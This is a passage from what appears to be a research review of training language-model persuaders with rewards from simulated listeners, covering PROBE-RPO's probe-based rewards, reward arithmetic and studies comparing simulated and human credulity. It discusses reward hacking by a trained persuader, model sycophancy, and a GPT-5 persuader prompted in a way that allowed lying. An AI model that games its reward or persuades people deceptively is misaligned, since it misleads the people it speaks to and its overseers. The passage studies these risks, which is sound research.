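Turn 3 raises B from −0.98 to 0.45, and half of that rise is about 0.72. Turn 4 raises it to 0.94, for a reward of about 0.24. The two rewards add up to 0.96, which is half the distance from −0.98 to 0.94. The value in between, 0.45, has dropped out, because it counts once as a gain and once as a starting point. The same happens to every intermediate value in a conversation of T turns:

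r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) = [B(T) − B(0)] / 2

The total therefore depends only on where the listener starts and ends, so the round trips that ToMAP's formula could reward earn nothing here.

The program credits each message with the rewards from its own turn and all later turns. In the example, the opening question gets 1.00, the 30-day plan 0.99, the message after it 0.27 and the last message 0.03. The opening question therefore gets credit for the later breakthrough, which it wouldn't get from a single-turn reward. But a useless opening message would have received the same credit here, so finding out whether the question helped requires comparing this conversation with other attempts.

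For that comparison, the program subtracts the group's average reward per turn from each turn's reward. This makes the total depend on length, although Liu and colleagues are right that a persuader can't inflate the original sum above by prolonging a conversation. Suppose two conversations each earn 0.9, one in three turns and the other in six. The average is 0.2 per turn, so the short conversation scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the long one 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. As long as the average is positive, training favours quick gains. This may be one reason the trained persuader's conversations lasted 5.7 turns on average, compared with 8.1 for the untrained model, although more frequent acceptance also shortens them.

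With the per-turn rewards alone, a persuader could keep the listener happy without ever asking for a decision. Liu and colleagues therefore add a final reward of 3 for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model's grade for the persuader's strategy adds or subtracts up to 2 more. The whole reward is

R = decision + judge's grade + λ × [r(1) + … + r(T)]

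where λ is the weight on the per-turn rewards, 0.5 in the main run. The probes take about 0.31 seconds per turn, as long as a call to a judge of the same size. They save memory, not time, because the listener model is already loaded.

### Results on the training listener

The persuader is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and separate copies of Qwen3-14B play the listener and the judge. The published persuader is the version from update 60 of 182, after 3,840 training conversations. (The main text gives 1,800 training scenarios, but the paper's breakdown of the data lists 1,468, plus 200 for validation.) The test uses 120 new scenarios with the same listener model and allows ten turns instead of six. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in each state, with both kinds of undecided ending under "pending".

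| Persuader | Accept | Conditional | Pending | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE-RPO | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |
| Decision and judge's grade | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Decision only | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Per-turn rewards only | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 25.8 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |

PROBE-RPO won full acceptance in 63 of the 120 scenarios, compared with 43 for the strongest version without per-turn rewards. The extra acceptances came from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided, and PROBE-RPO also had more rejections. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the five prompted models, but none of the five was among the strongest models of 2026. PROBE-RPO also had the highest full-acceptance rate with two listeners it had not trained on.

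The trained persuader begins with a question about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of conversations, and moves to detailed plans and requests for commitment later. Liu and colleagues say this structure emerged without any instruction about the order of moves. That seems to conflict with their own prompt, which instructs every persuader to "Diagnose first" and to build a justification before making the request. The judge also rewards early questions. Training appears to have made a small model much better at following this advice, which is a real but less surprising improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well a persuader follows the prompt.

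Ambivalent listeners were the hardest to win over. PROBE-RPO got full acceptance from 23.5% of them, compared with 60.0% of listeners with a firm belief and 63.9% of those with a threatened identity. None of the ambivalent listeners rejected the proposal, however. Ambivalence was the most common kind of resistance in the training data, so a lack of practice can't explain the low acceptance rate. But only 17 test scenarios had ambivalent listeners.

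### Receptive listeners who don't commit

The weight λ makes a large difference. After 60 updates, full acceptance was 21.7% with λ = 0, 52.5% with λ = 0.5 and 25.0% with λ = 1.

With a weight of 0 on the per-turn rewards, the persuader learned nothing from 21% of groups because all four attempts earned exactly the same final reward. This share rose to about 35% late in training as the conversations became more alike. With a weight of 0.5, the final rewards were identical in only 10% of groups, and the per-turn rewards still separated the attempts in 83% of those.

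With a weight of 1, the persuader made listeners receptive but often failed to get their agreement. The probes barely distinguish full from conditional acceptance, because a listener who accepts conditionally has already answered "Yes" to nearly every probe question. At a weight of 0.5, the per-turn rewards added an average of 0.479 to conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 to those that ended in conditional acceptance, while the decision rewards for these outcomes differ by 2. The best version trained with a weight of 1 left listeners with the same average belief as PROBE-RPO, 0.67. But among conversations that ended with a belief above 0.5, it got full acceptance in 38.5%, compared with 67.0% for PROBE-RPO.

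Liu and colleagues traced this to particular moves by labelling 5,108 of the persuaders' messages. Of the thirteen moves, spelling out who would do what, and by when, had the strongest association with acceptance but the lowest per-turn rewards. Questions about the listener's concerns had the highest per-turn rewards but no significant association with acceptance. These are averages with many exceptions, such as the 30-day plan in the example, which received most of that conversation's reward.

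The comparison of weights is less reliable than it looks, because Liu and colleagues trained one run per weight and tested seven saved versions in all, on the same 120 scenarios they used to report the final result. With a weight of 0, acceptance rose from 21.7% after 60 updates to 35.8% after 80, and they tested no later version of that run, so training without per-turn rewards might be slower rather than worse. The decline at a weight of 1 is easier to believe, because acceptance fell from 30.0% to 25.0% to 17.5% over successive tests.

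Two experiments on other tasks also favour a moderate weight for per-turn rewards. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions and rewarded each rise in the probability that the player model gave to the secret word. Their 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of games, against 24.4% with a reward for the final result only. A weight of 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. These weights aren't comparable with PROBE-RPO's, because Auzina and colleagues use a logarithm with no upper limit. In *TRACE* (2026), which trains search agents, per-turn rewards also worked best at a moderate weight, as a supplement to the final reward. Both tasks have a correct answer, so growing confidence in it is progress, whereas a listener in a persuasion task may be growing more convinced of something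 false.

It also isn't clear that PROBE-RPO works by finding the right turns. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports that agents using software tools learned better from a final reward spread evenly over all turns than from one concentrated on turns that seemed important. It included a control with shuffled credit. Liu and colleagues have no such control, so their gain could come partly from having some signal in groups that would otherwise have none.

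Acceptance during training predicted test results poorly. It peaked at 58.3% with a weight of 1 and at 52.1% with a weight of 0.5, but the run with a weight of 0.5 scored higher in the test. Between updates 60 and 80, the run with a weight of 1 kept improving in training while its test result fell.

Liu and colleagues also checked for reward hacking. They reasoned that if a persuader found a trick for triggering acceptance, its decision rewards would rise while the judge's grade for its strategy fell. At weights of 0 and 0.5, the two rose together over training, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.53. At a weight of 1, the correlation was −0.29, which they treat as an early warning. The positive correlations are weak evidence against reward hacking because the judge's grade is part of the reward, so training pushes both measures up whether or not the strategy merits a higher grade. The judge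 is also the same model as the listener and may share its weaknesses, and none of the judge's criteria concerns truth.

### Is it a belief?

Two of the three questions are about the persuader's performance, and the third is about a change in the listener's openness. None is about whether the proposal is a good idea. B averages −0.96 before the persuader has written anything. Liu and colleagues use this as the starting belief, but it doesn't have to mean that the listener is strongly opposed, because "no" is the correct answer to whether a persuader who hasn't spoken has shown understanding. Part of the early rise in B may therefore reflect only that a conversation has begun.

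The readings also show little about degrees of belief, since 83% of scores are above 0.95 or below −0.95. The signal arrives after every turn, but most of it comes in a few jumps. In the example, two turns account for 96% of the reward.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the philosophers Keeling and Street (2024) argue that the probability of "Yes" isn't a straightforward measure of a model's confidence in a claim. The model could also agree by writing "sure", or give a legitimate answer that is neither yes nor no, such as "perhaps". Two wordings of the same question can produce different probabilities. Liu and colleagues fixed one wording for each question in advance. According to *My Answer is C* (2024), first-token probabilities can also badly misrepresent the answer a chat model goes on to write.

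Models may also favour one answer to yes/no questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, none of them Qwen, English questions about legal texts and found that they favoured "No", in most cases even when "No" signalled agreement. "Yes" is the favourable answer to all three probes, so a similar bias in the listener would lower B. The program subtracts one reading from the next, which would cancel a constant bias but not one that varied over the conversation.

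A reward that doesn't measure a real belief could still be useful if it predicts what the listener does, and there is better evidence that it does. When conversations from a test set of 720 were paired at random, one that ended in full acceptance and one that didn't, the accepting conversation had the higher total of per-turn rewards in 88% of pairs. Role-playing models don't always show this much agreement between what they report and what they do. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked models how traits such as age would affect the money a character sends in a trust game, and then had them play the characters. The typical rank correlation between prediction and play ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the form of the question.

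Even in PersuArena, the probes don't always match the decision. When Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to persuade the same senior scientist, B reached 1.0 by turn 6. The scientist then spent four turns promising to review the plan, and the conversation ended without a decision. The probes record a simulated listener's report about itself, and the same model produces both the report and the decision it predicts. The program can't take this reading from a person, and Liu and colleagues haven't tested the persuader on people.

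## Are simulated listeners easier to persuade than people?

PROBE-RPO's full-acceptance rate of 52.5% was measured on a Qwen model playing a critical care chief or a senior scientist. The rate would be weaker evidence of how well PROBE-RPO persuades people if such listeners give in more easily than people do. A simulated listener is credulous if it changes its position more than people would in response to the same message. In several experiments that put people and language models through the same procedure, many of the simulated listeners were credulous, but how credulous they were varied widely with the model, the prompt and the message.

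### Real people and their copies

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tried to strengthen support for environmentally friendly behaviour among real people, simulated copies of those people, and invented personas. Each copy was a language model that played one of the real participants using that person's data. Participants read a fixed statement, talked to a standard chatbot or talked to a personalised one. Each format came in four versions, for a total of twelve conditions. The versions appealed to moral values, connected the topic to the participant's future self, focused on concrete actions, or left the strategy to the chatbot.

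The real participants barely changed their attitudes. On a climate-belief scale from 0 to 100, simulated copies of them rose about 7.5 points more than they did, and invented personas rose about 11.1 points more. Using real people's data therefore removed about a third of the gap between simulated and real listeners.

The preprint's abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, which doesn't match three groups of 1,200. The abstract of the published version, *From Synthetic to Human* (2025), corrects the total to 3,600. The preprint's analysis covers 1,129 people, 1,129 copies and 1,200 invented personas, or 3,458 in all. With groups this large, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The preprint doesn't name the language model that played the participants, which is a bigger problem because readers can't tell which models the result applies to. In the chatbot conditions, participants'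 replies also shaped the conversation, so a person and their copy didn't receive exactly the same messages.

### When credulity misleads training

If simulated listeners are easier to persuade than people, any persuasion score measured on them will be too high. Training on them may also teach the persuader the wrong lessons if the difference is larger for some messages than for others.

Suppose three attempts at the same task would move a person by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a credulous simulated listener by 10, 20 and 30. In group-relative training, both sets of rewards give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the persuader learns the same thing from either listener, although the gains measured on the simulated one are ten times too large. But if the simulated listener moves by 30, 20 and 10 instead, training makes the worst message more likely and the best one less likely.

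In Doudkin and colleagues' study, the simulated groups moved too far on average. To find out whether they moved too far for the wrong messages, researchers would have to vary the quality of the persuasion and check whether the simulated listeners respond differently.

### How people's opinions move during a conversation

Moore and colleagues ran this test as part of PersuasionTrace, a platform they published in June 2026. Listeners rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each message and at the end. The first listeners were people in the United States. GPT-5 argued against the side each participant leaned towards, in messages of up to 300 characters, and its prompt allowed it to lie.

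GPT-5 did change people's views. In the main comparisons, 32 people discussed set claims, 106 discussed a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, and 24 used a voice version. Views in all three groups shifted significantly more than in a control group, whose members rated one claim while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. However, the control group had only nine people.

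Another 84 people discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. A clustering program split them into a group of 44, who moved an average of 4 points towards GPT-5's side, and a group of 40, who moved an average of 44 points. The second group shifted sharply at the start and then drifted partway back. Moore and colleagues set the program to find two clusters, so it would have returned two even if people varied smoothly, and they acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall.

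The average shift across all 84 people is about 23 points, far more than Doudkin and colleagues' participants moved, so it would be wrong to assume that real people rarely change their answers. The drift back also matters for training, because a reward given after each message, like ToMAP's, would count an early jump in full. The persuader would lose reward for the decline only if a later message were penalized for it.

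Moore and colleagues also scored GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, to emotion and to the speaker's own credibility. Among the 32 people who discussed set claims, those who saw more appeals to credibility shifted less. The association was barely significant, but the same pattern appeared in 750 debates from an earlier study by Salvi and colleagues. Appeals to logic and emotion had no clear association with the final shift in either dataset. But among the 84 people who discussed social media, emotional appeals were more common in conversations with people from the high-movement cluster. These are correlations, and GPT-5 may have changed its style to suit how a conversation was going.

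### A listener made from related beliefs

A language model sets the level of agreement in two of the simulated listeners that Moore and colleagues compared, the plain role-player and the one whose prompt describes its beliefs. In their Bayesian listener, a separate program tracks the beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of statements with probabilities and links that specify how the probability of one statement depends on the others. The network for the social media claim, for example, might include the related belief that feeds of short videos reduce people's attention span.

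To build the networks, Gemini 3 Flash generates four related beliefs for each claim and the links between them. A smaller model based on Llama then scores every combination of true and false, and these scores determine the strength of the links. Finally, a program removes links and beliefs with no consistent effect, leaving an average of 3.45 related beliefs for each of the 27 claims. The networks use no survey data from people, so they reflect which beliefs the language models associate with each other.

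When a message arrives, GPT-5.4-mini splits it into separate arguments. It scores each argument for its relevance to each belief, for how strongly it supports the persuader's side, and for its use of logic, credibility and emotion. Each simulated person responds to only one of these three kinds of appeal. For an argument on the persuader's side, the program multiplies the odds of the belief by

1 + f × u, with f = relevance × force / 3 and u = 2 × (support − 0.5)

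Support and relevance run from 0 to 1, and force depends on how well the argument's style suits the simulated person. For example, an argument with a support score of 0.9 has a u of 0.8, and if f is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.4. A belief with a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.4 to 1, so its probability rises to 0.58. If the claim has a probability of 0.8 when the belief is true and 0.4 when it is false, the claim's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.63. A good argument about a related belief therefore moves the claim by only a few percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini reads the arguments and writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs, but it doesn't set the new level of agreement.

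### Persuasion by repetition

Moore and colleagues tested whether the listeners could tell an argument from an empty assertion by using a persuader that sends the same sentence on every turn. If it supports a claim, it writes "This proposition is true" followed by the claim, and if it opposes the claim, it writes that the proposition is false. They subtracted the listener's average movement with GPT-5 from its average movement with this script. The table gives the result and those of three other tests. Movements and errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.076 means 7.6 points out of 100.

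| Test | Plain listener | Beliefs described in the prompt | Bayesian listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra movement for the repeated sentence | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 |
| Rank of the repeated sentence among six persuaders | 2nd | 1st | 6th |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 |
| Replay error | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 |

The repeated sentence moved both prompted listeners further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, a plain listener's agreement with the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet started at 0.027. It was 0.030 after GPT-5's arguments and 0.92 after the repeated sentence. The paper labels this case "opposes stance" but doesn't make clear whether the persuader or the listener was opposed. If it was the persuader, the listener moved towards a claim it had just been told was false. The test would still count this as responsiveness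 to repetition, because it measures only the size of a movement and not its direction. Either way, no sensible model of a person would go from firm rejection to near-total agreement because of one repeated sentence.

The script fails to persuade the Bayesian listener largely because of how the listener is designed. Moore and colleagues' scoring guide doesn't count mere assertion as a logical appeal, and a bare sentence makes no appeal to emotion or credibility either. If it scores zero on all three, f is zero, the multiplier is 1 and no belief changes. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but it doesn't establish that people would react the same way, because nobody tried the repeated sentence on people.

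The ranking in the table comes from a larger test, in which each persuader had 405 conversations with each listener. The script competed with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. It beat four of these five models with the plain listener and all five when the prompt described the listener's beliefs, but it came last with the Bayesian listener. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive with the Bayesian listener than with the other two. Such uneven credulity misleads training, because a developer who trained a persuader on either prompted listener would be rewarding it for becoming more like the script and less like some of the strongest models available at the time of the study. The Bayesian listener's ranking is more plausible, but it is unconfirmed because Moore and colleagues didn't test the six persuaders on people.

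### Easier in one direction

The third row of the table covers a different kind of unevenness, between arguing for a claim and arguing against it. Moore and colleagues paired conversations in which the persuader argued for and against the same claim, with the listener starting equally far from the persuader's position in both. In one pair, the claim was that felons should regain the right to vote. A listener whose prompt described its beliefs moved from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued for the claim, but one that started at 0.99 stayed there when GPT-5 argued against it.

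Across 54 such pairs, the average gap was 0.154 for the plain listener, twice that of the Bayesian one. Some of this is noise, because the measure also counts chance differences between two conversations. But the felons example is too extreme to be explained by chance alone. Moore and colleagues mention earlier findings that language models are sometimes easier to persuade to support liberal positions than to oppose them. A persuader trained on such a listener would earn large rewards for almost any message on one side of an issue and almost none on the other. In group-relative training, it would learn little from either side, because all the attempts in a group would earn nearly the same reward.

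### Why the average error looks the same

The replay test in the last row comes closest to comparing simulated listeners with particular people. Moore and colleagues started each simulated listener with the beliefs of a real participant in the social media discussions, let it have the conversation, and compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started from a similar position. The error is the average of three differences: in final agreement with the claim, in final agreement with related beliefs, and in how far those related beliefs moved.

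The errors of the best and worst simulated listeners differ by 0.0025, or a quarter of a point out of 100, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot. When they used real participants in place of simulated ones, the error was 0.1507, higher than for any of the simulations. People who start with similar beliefs react very differently, so one person's reaction predicts another's poorly. A simulated listener that always ends up near the average can therefore have a lower error than a real person without reacting more like a person.

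The replay also covers only one claim, and its conversations contain ordinary arguments. A plain listener can pass this kind of test and still fail badly on a message that no sensible persuader would send. A persuader in training may send such messages, so those failures matter more for training than the average error does.

### Customers who make things easy

Simulated people can also be too agreeable when nobody is trying to change their opinion. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests about flights and online orders from a customer, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared the results with those of 31 simulated customers on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

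The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, completing up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to be polite, write at length and provide all their details at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while several simulated customers tried another approach. Agreeableness only partly explains the higher success rate, because an agent also does better when the customer supplies the right order number at the start.

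Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index of how closely a simulated customer resembles a real one. People compared with other people scored 92.7 out of 100, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Four models trained specifically to imitate people didn't close the gap either. The agent did worse with these four than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complex instructions.

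GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the rating scale and was more willing to use the agent again, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Its more generous impressions of the agent are especially relevant to persuasion rewards because two of PROBE-RPO's three probe questions are about impressions of this sort. Liu and colleagues' listener is a different model and may not share this bias, but a language model's favourable answer to such questions is weak evidence that a person would agree.

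The human customers were paid participants acting out written instructions, so they were simulating somebody too. A real passenger who has lost a booking would probably be less patient than a participant playing one. If so, the comparison understates how much easier simulated customers are to deal with than real ones.

### Listeners that move too little, or in both directions

Not all of the evidence suggests that simulated listeners are easier to persuade than people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They answered on a five-point scale, read three comments from ChangeMyView on each topic and answered again. Six language models then simulated each participant. The models were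 prompted with that person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, and were given the same comments.

Five of the six models showed no systematic lean in their final opinions. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers differed from people's by an average of 0.12 of a step. This is good evidence that simulated listeners don't all drift towards one side of an issue, but weaker evidence about how easily they are persuaded. Some participants read comments that mostly favoured the claim and others read comments that mostly opposed it, so a listener that overreacted to both would still match people on average. When Pohl and colleagues separated the results by topic and by set of comments, they found differences that had cancelled each other out.

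The models also changed their opinions more often than people did. People who read the comments usually kept the same answer, though those who did change tended to move further than the models. When unchanged answers are included, the average change was slightly larger for the models. This is milder credulity than in the censorship example, but a reward based on small changes in a rating would still respond to many shifts that people wouldn't have made.

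These results also depended on giving the models a real person's starting opinion. When the models had to guess that opinion from the rest of the profile, all six models' final opinions differed significantly from people's. The listeners in ToMAP and in Cheng and You's experiments start from opinions that the model generates, which is closer to the condition in which Pohl and colleagues' simulations failed.

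Some simulated listeners are harder to persuade than people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares human listeners with a "rational bot" whose choice depends on what it values and what information the persuader discloses. In the experiment closest to real persuasion, OpenAI's o3 model persuaded 66% of the human listeners, and human persuaders persuaded 45%. Disclosing the same information to the bot would have succeeded far less often in both cases. People were evidently responding to something other than the facts the bot needed, and a persuader trained on the bot would get no reward for it.

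Some ordinary language models also resist persuasion. Phi-4 didn't change its position in the minimum-wage conversation, and some models reject ChangeMyView arguments that did change people's minds. The wording of the claim can also matter. Pohl and colleagues showed half of the participants a statement in favour of universal basic income and half a statement against it. Gemini 3 Flash lowered its support for a basic income by 0.54 of a step when rating the favourable statement, but by only 0.05 when rating the unfavourable one. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively. Calling a model credulous therefore means little without saying what the prompt asked and what the messages argued.

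### Proposed causes and how well researchers have tested them

If simulated listeners are easier to persuade than people, the usual suspected cause is instruction-tuning, the stage of training that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows requests. Developers reward answers that users like, and users often like agreement. Anthis and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a direct consequence of this training and may therefore be harder to remove from simulations than other distortions. They point to a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people in a trust game and, unlike people, became more trusting when told that it needed to trust the other player.

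Pohl and colleagues tested a version of this explanation with OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. They found no general trend towards better or worse simulation as this later training progressed. The test covers only one family. It also measures the accuracy of the final opinions, so it could miss an increase in credulity that other changes offset. Anthis and colleagues report mixed results from a comparison with base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. The explanation remains plausible, but direct evidence for it is weak.

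The procedure itself may also cause some of the change, because an instruction-tuned model that reads comments and is then asked for its updated opinion may treat the update as the task. Pohl and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the frequent small shifts, but didn't test it. They cite a study by Rieger and Roesler in which language models adjusted their estimates towards advice far more readily than people did and rarely kept their original judgment. That result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it. A developer could check by giving the listener an irrelevant conversation before the final question, as Moore and colleagues did with their human control group. Any remaining shift would be due to the request for an updated opinion.

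Pohl and colleagues also found that models choose neutral answers too often. Most training experiments start with a listener who opposes the claim, so drift towards the middle of the scale would count as successful persuasion. ToMAP's persuader moved its listener from an average of 0.25 to 0.48, just short of neutral. Drift can't explain all of that change, because other persuaders moved the same listener less over the same number of turns, but it might explain part of the change each persuader produced.

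A simulated listener also has nothing at stake, whereas a person who comes to agree that people should fly less may feel obliged to give up a holiday. None of these experiments varied the stakes for both people and models. People with something at stake can still be persuaded, since GPT-5 also shifted the participants who were discussing their own decisions.

The lack of a memory and an identity to defend is a related explanation. Within a conversation, a simulated listener does have a record of what it said, and Moore and colleagues put the starting opinion into the prompts of both language-model listeners. What it lacks is the rest of a life in which the opinion had a place. Three results bear on whether a prompt can supply this:

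- Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts of three models. This had no consistent effect on how well the models matched people.
- Describing related beliefs in the prompt didn't help Moore and colleagues' listener. It was more responsive to repetition than the plain listener, and its gap between arguing for and against was larger.
- Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5 mini based on the differences they had found. On 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with real people.

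These results give reason to doubt that instructions can make a simulated listener stubborn, including PersuArena's written rules about threats to identity, although none of the studies tested those rules. Moore and colleagues got a more resistant listener by taking the decision away from the language model. But their program differs from the prompted listeners in several ways. It stores beliefs as numbers, splits messages into arguments, ignores styles that don't suit the simulated person and limits how much one argument can change a belief. Without testing versions that have only some of these features, we can't tell whether the network of beliefs matters or whether a simple limit on each change would work as well.

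Anthis and colleagues suggest instead that developers ask the model to predict a person's reaction as an outside expert, rather than play that person. In the largest test they review, Hewitt and colleagues used this kind of prompt to have GPT-4 predict the results of 70 experiments on Americans. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. This shows that GPT-4 could tell strong effects from weak ones, but not that it predicted their size correctly, because doubling every prediction wouldn't change a measure based on correlation. Getting the order right matters most for group-relative training.

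Asking a model to predict someone else's response may introduce a different bias, however. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which compares models' judgments in the first person and as observers, discusses the third-person effect, which is people's tendency to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. If language models have picked up this belief from human writing, a model in the role of expert would also overestimate how easily people are persuaded.

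## Are simulated listeners moved by the same arguments as people?

A model can still learn to persuade people from a simulated listener that is too easily persuaded, if the messages that move the listener most would also move people most. Researchers have studied this match less than the size of opinion shifts. In the most direct comparison so far, language models were only slightly better than chance at identifying which arguments had changed people's minds.

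### Why the order matters more than the size

Group-relative training divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every opinion shift by ten makes no difference. Nor does adding the same amount to every shift. Suppose three messages would move a person by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a credulous listener by 12, 14 and 16. The mean is 4 in the first case and 14 in the second, but the standard deviation is 1.63 in both, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 either way. The persuader learns exactly what it would have learned from the person. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives −1, 0 and 1, again in both cases.)

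*MO-GRPO* (2025) briefly proves the general rule. If a listener turns every reward r into a × r + b, where a is positive, subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. A listener can therefore exaggerate every effect by the same amount or the same factor without changing what the persuader learns.

A simulated listener that ranks arguments in the opposite order from people trains the persuader in the wrong direction, and one whose opinion shifts by the same amount after every argument teaches it nothing. A listener that accepts almost everything may do more harm, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whatever differences remain. For example, shifts of 15.9, 16.0 and 16.1 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, even if the differences are pure chance.

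The spacing of the rewards also has some effect. Suppose three messages move the listener by 2, 4 and 60, because the third contains a phrase that always persuades this listener. The order is still right, but the advantages are now −0.74, −0.67 and 1.41. Training discourages the second message almost as strongly as the first, although a person would find the second clearly better. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that as one reward in a group grows, the contrast among the others disappears.

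### When the size matters after all

This tolerance for exaggeration comes from dividing by each group's standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of training with unreliable rewards, that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops this division. A constant added to every reward still cancels, but a simulated listener that shifts ten times as much as a person produces advantages ten times as large.

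If the simulated listener overreacts equally on every topic, developers can compensate by making smaller updates. But if it overreacts only on gun control, for example, that topic will dominate the training. *ViRA* (2026) points out that dividing by one number for the whole batch corrects only an exaggeration shared by all groups.

PPO, which Han and colleagues used for ToMAP, compares each reward with a learned estimate. The estimate can correct for a constant added to every reward, but larger differences between rewards still produce larger updates unless the developers rescale them. Exaggerated rewards can also outweigh the penalty for drifting away from the original model. The usual formula for GRPO, given in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), keeps this penalty separate from the normalised advantage, so exaggeration doesn't weaken it.

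When the reward has several parts, even GRPO no longer protects against a simulated listener that overstates how far people move. Suppose one message would move a person by 0.06 but has a repetition penalty of 0.05, while another would move them by 0.03 with no penalty. The second message has the higher total, 0.03 against 0.01. If the simulated listener moves ten times as far as the person, the repetitive message has the higher total, 0.55 against 0.30. *MO-GRPO* proves that rescaling one part of a combined reward can reverse a ranking like this.

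### Replies that changed a poster's mind

To test whether the same arguments move models and people, researchers need arguments whose effect on people is known. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, by Lin Chen, Yitong Chen and Yong Li (August 2026), takes them from ChangeMyView, where the person who starts a discussion publicly awards a delta symbol to a reply that changes their view. The researchers paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion, leaving out cases in which the delta came only after further exchanges. This produced 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts.

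Eight language models were told to play the original poster, shown one reply at a time, and asked whether it had changed their view. The prompts left out which replies had succeeded and included no information about the poster beyond the post itself.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

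Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half of the replies had succeeded, guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and these values mean that the models were wrong about 46% and 41% of the time. There was no clear difference between claims about facts, values and policy.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. Chen, Chen and Li call GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-32B receptive because these models accepted failed replies more often than they rejected successful ones. GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7 and Qwen2.5-72B showed the opposite pattern and were classed as resistant, while MiniMax-M2.5 made both mistakes about equally often. The two sizes of Qwen2.5 were in different groups. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the published errors.

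| Model | Accepted successful replies | Accepted unsuccessful replies | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 24% | 17% | 0.06 |

With equal numbers of successes and failures, kappa equals the first column minus the second. Gemini accepted about 80% of all replies and GLM about 33%, but they were almost equally bad at telling successful replies from failed ones. A developer who picked GLM because it is harder to persuade would get only a slightly more accurate ranking of replies.

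The last row comes from a second version of the experiment, in which the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers. All eight models accepted fewer replies of both kinds, and all became resistant. If they had picked up the third-person effect from human writing, they should have predicted more persuasion. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and is more inclined to give in, which would be a form of sycophancy.

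Changing the perspective in the prompt cut Gemini's acceptance from about 80% to about 20% without making it more likely to prefer the right arguments. The observer version brought the models' reliance on most features of the text closer to people's, but moved their reliance on the length of the reply further away. It also weakened arguments based on logic and evidence more than it weakened other appeals.

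### Is slight agreement enough for training?

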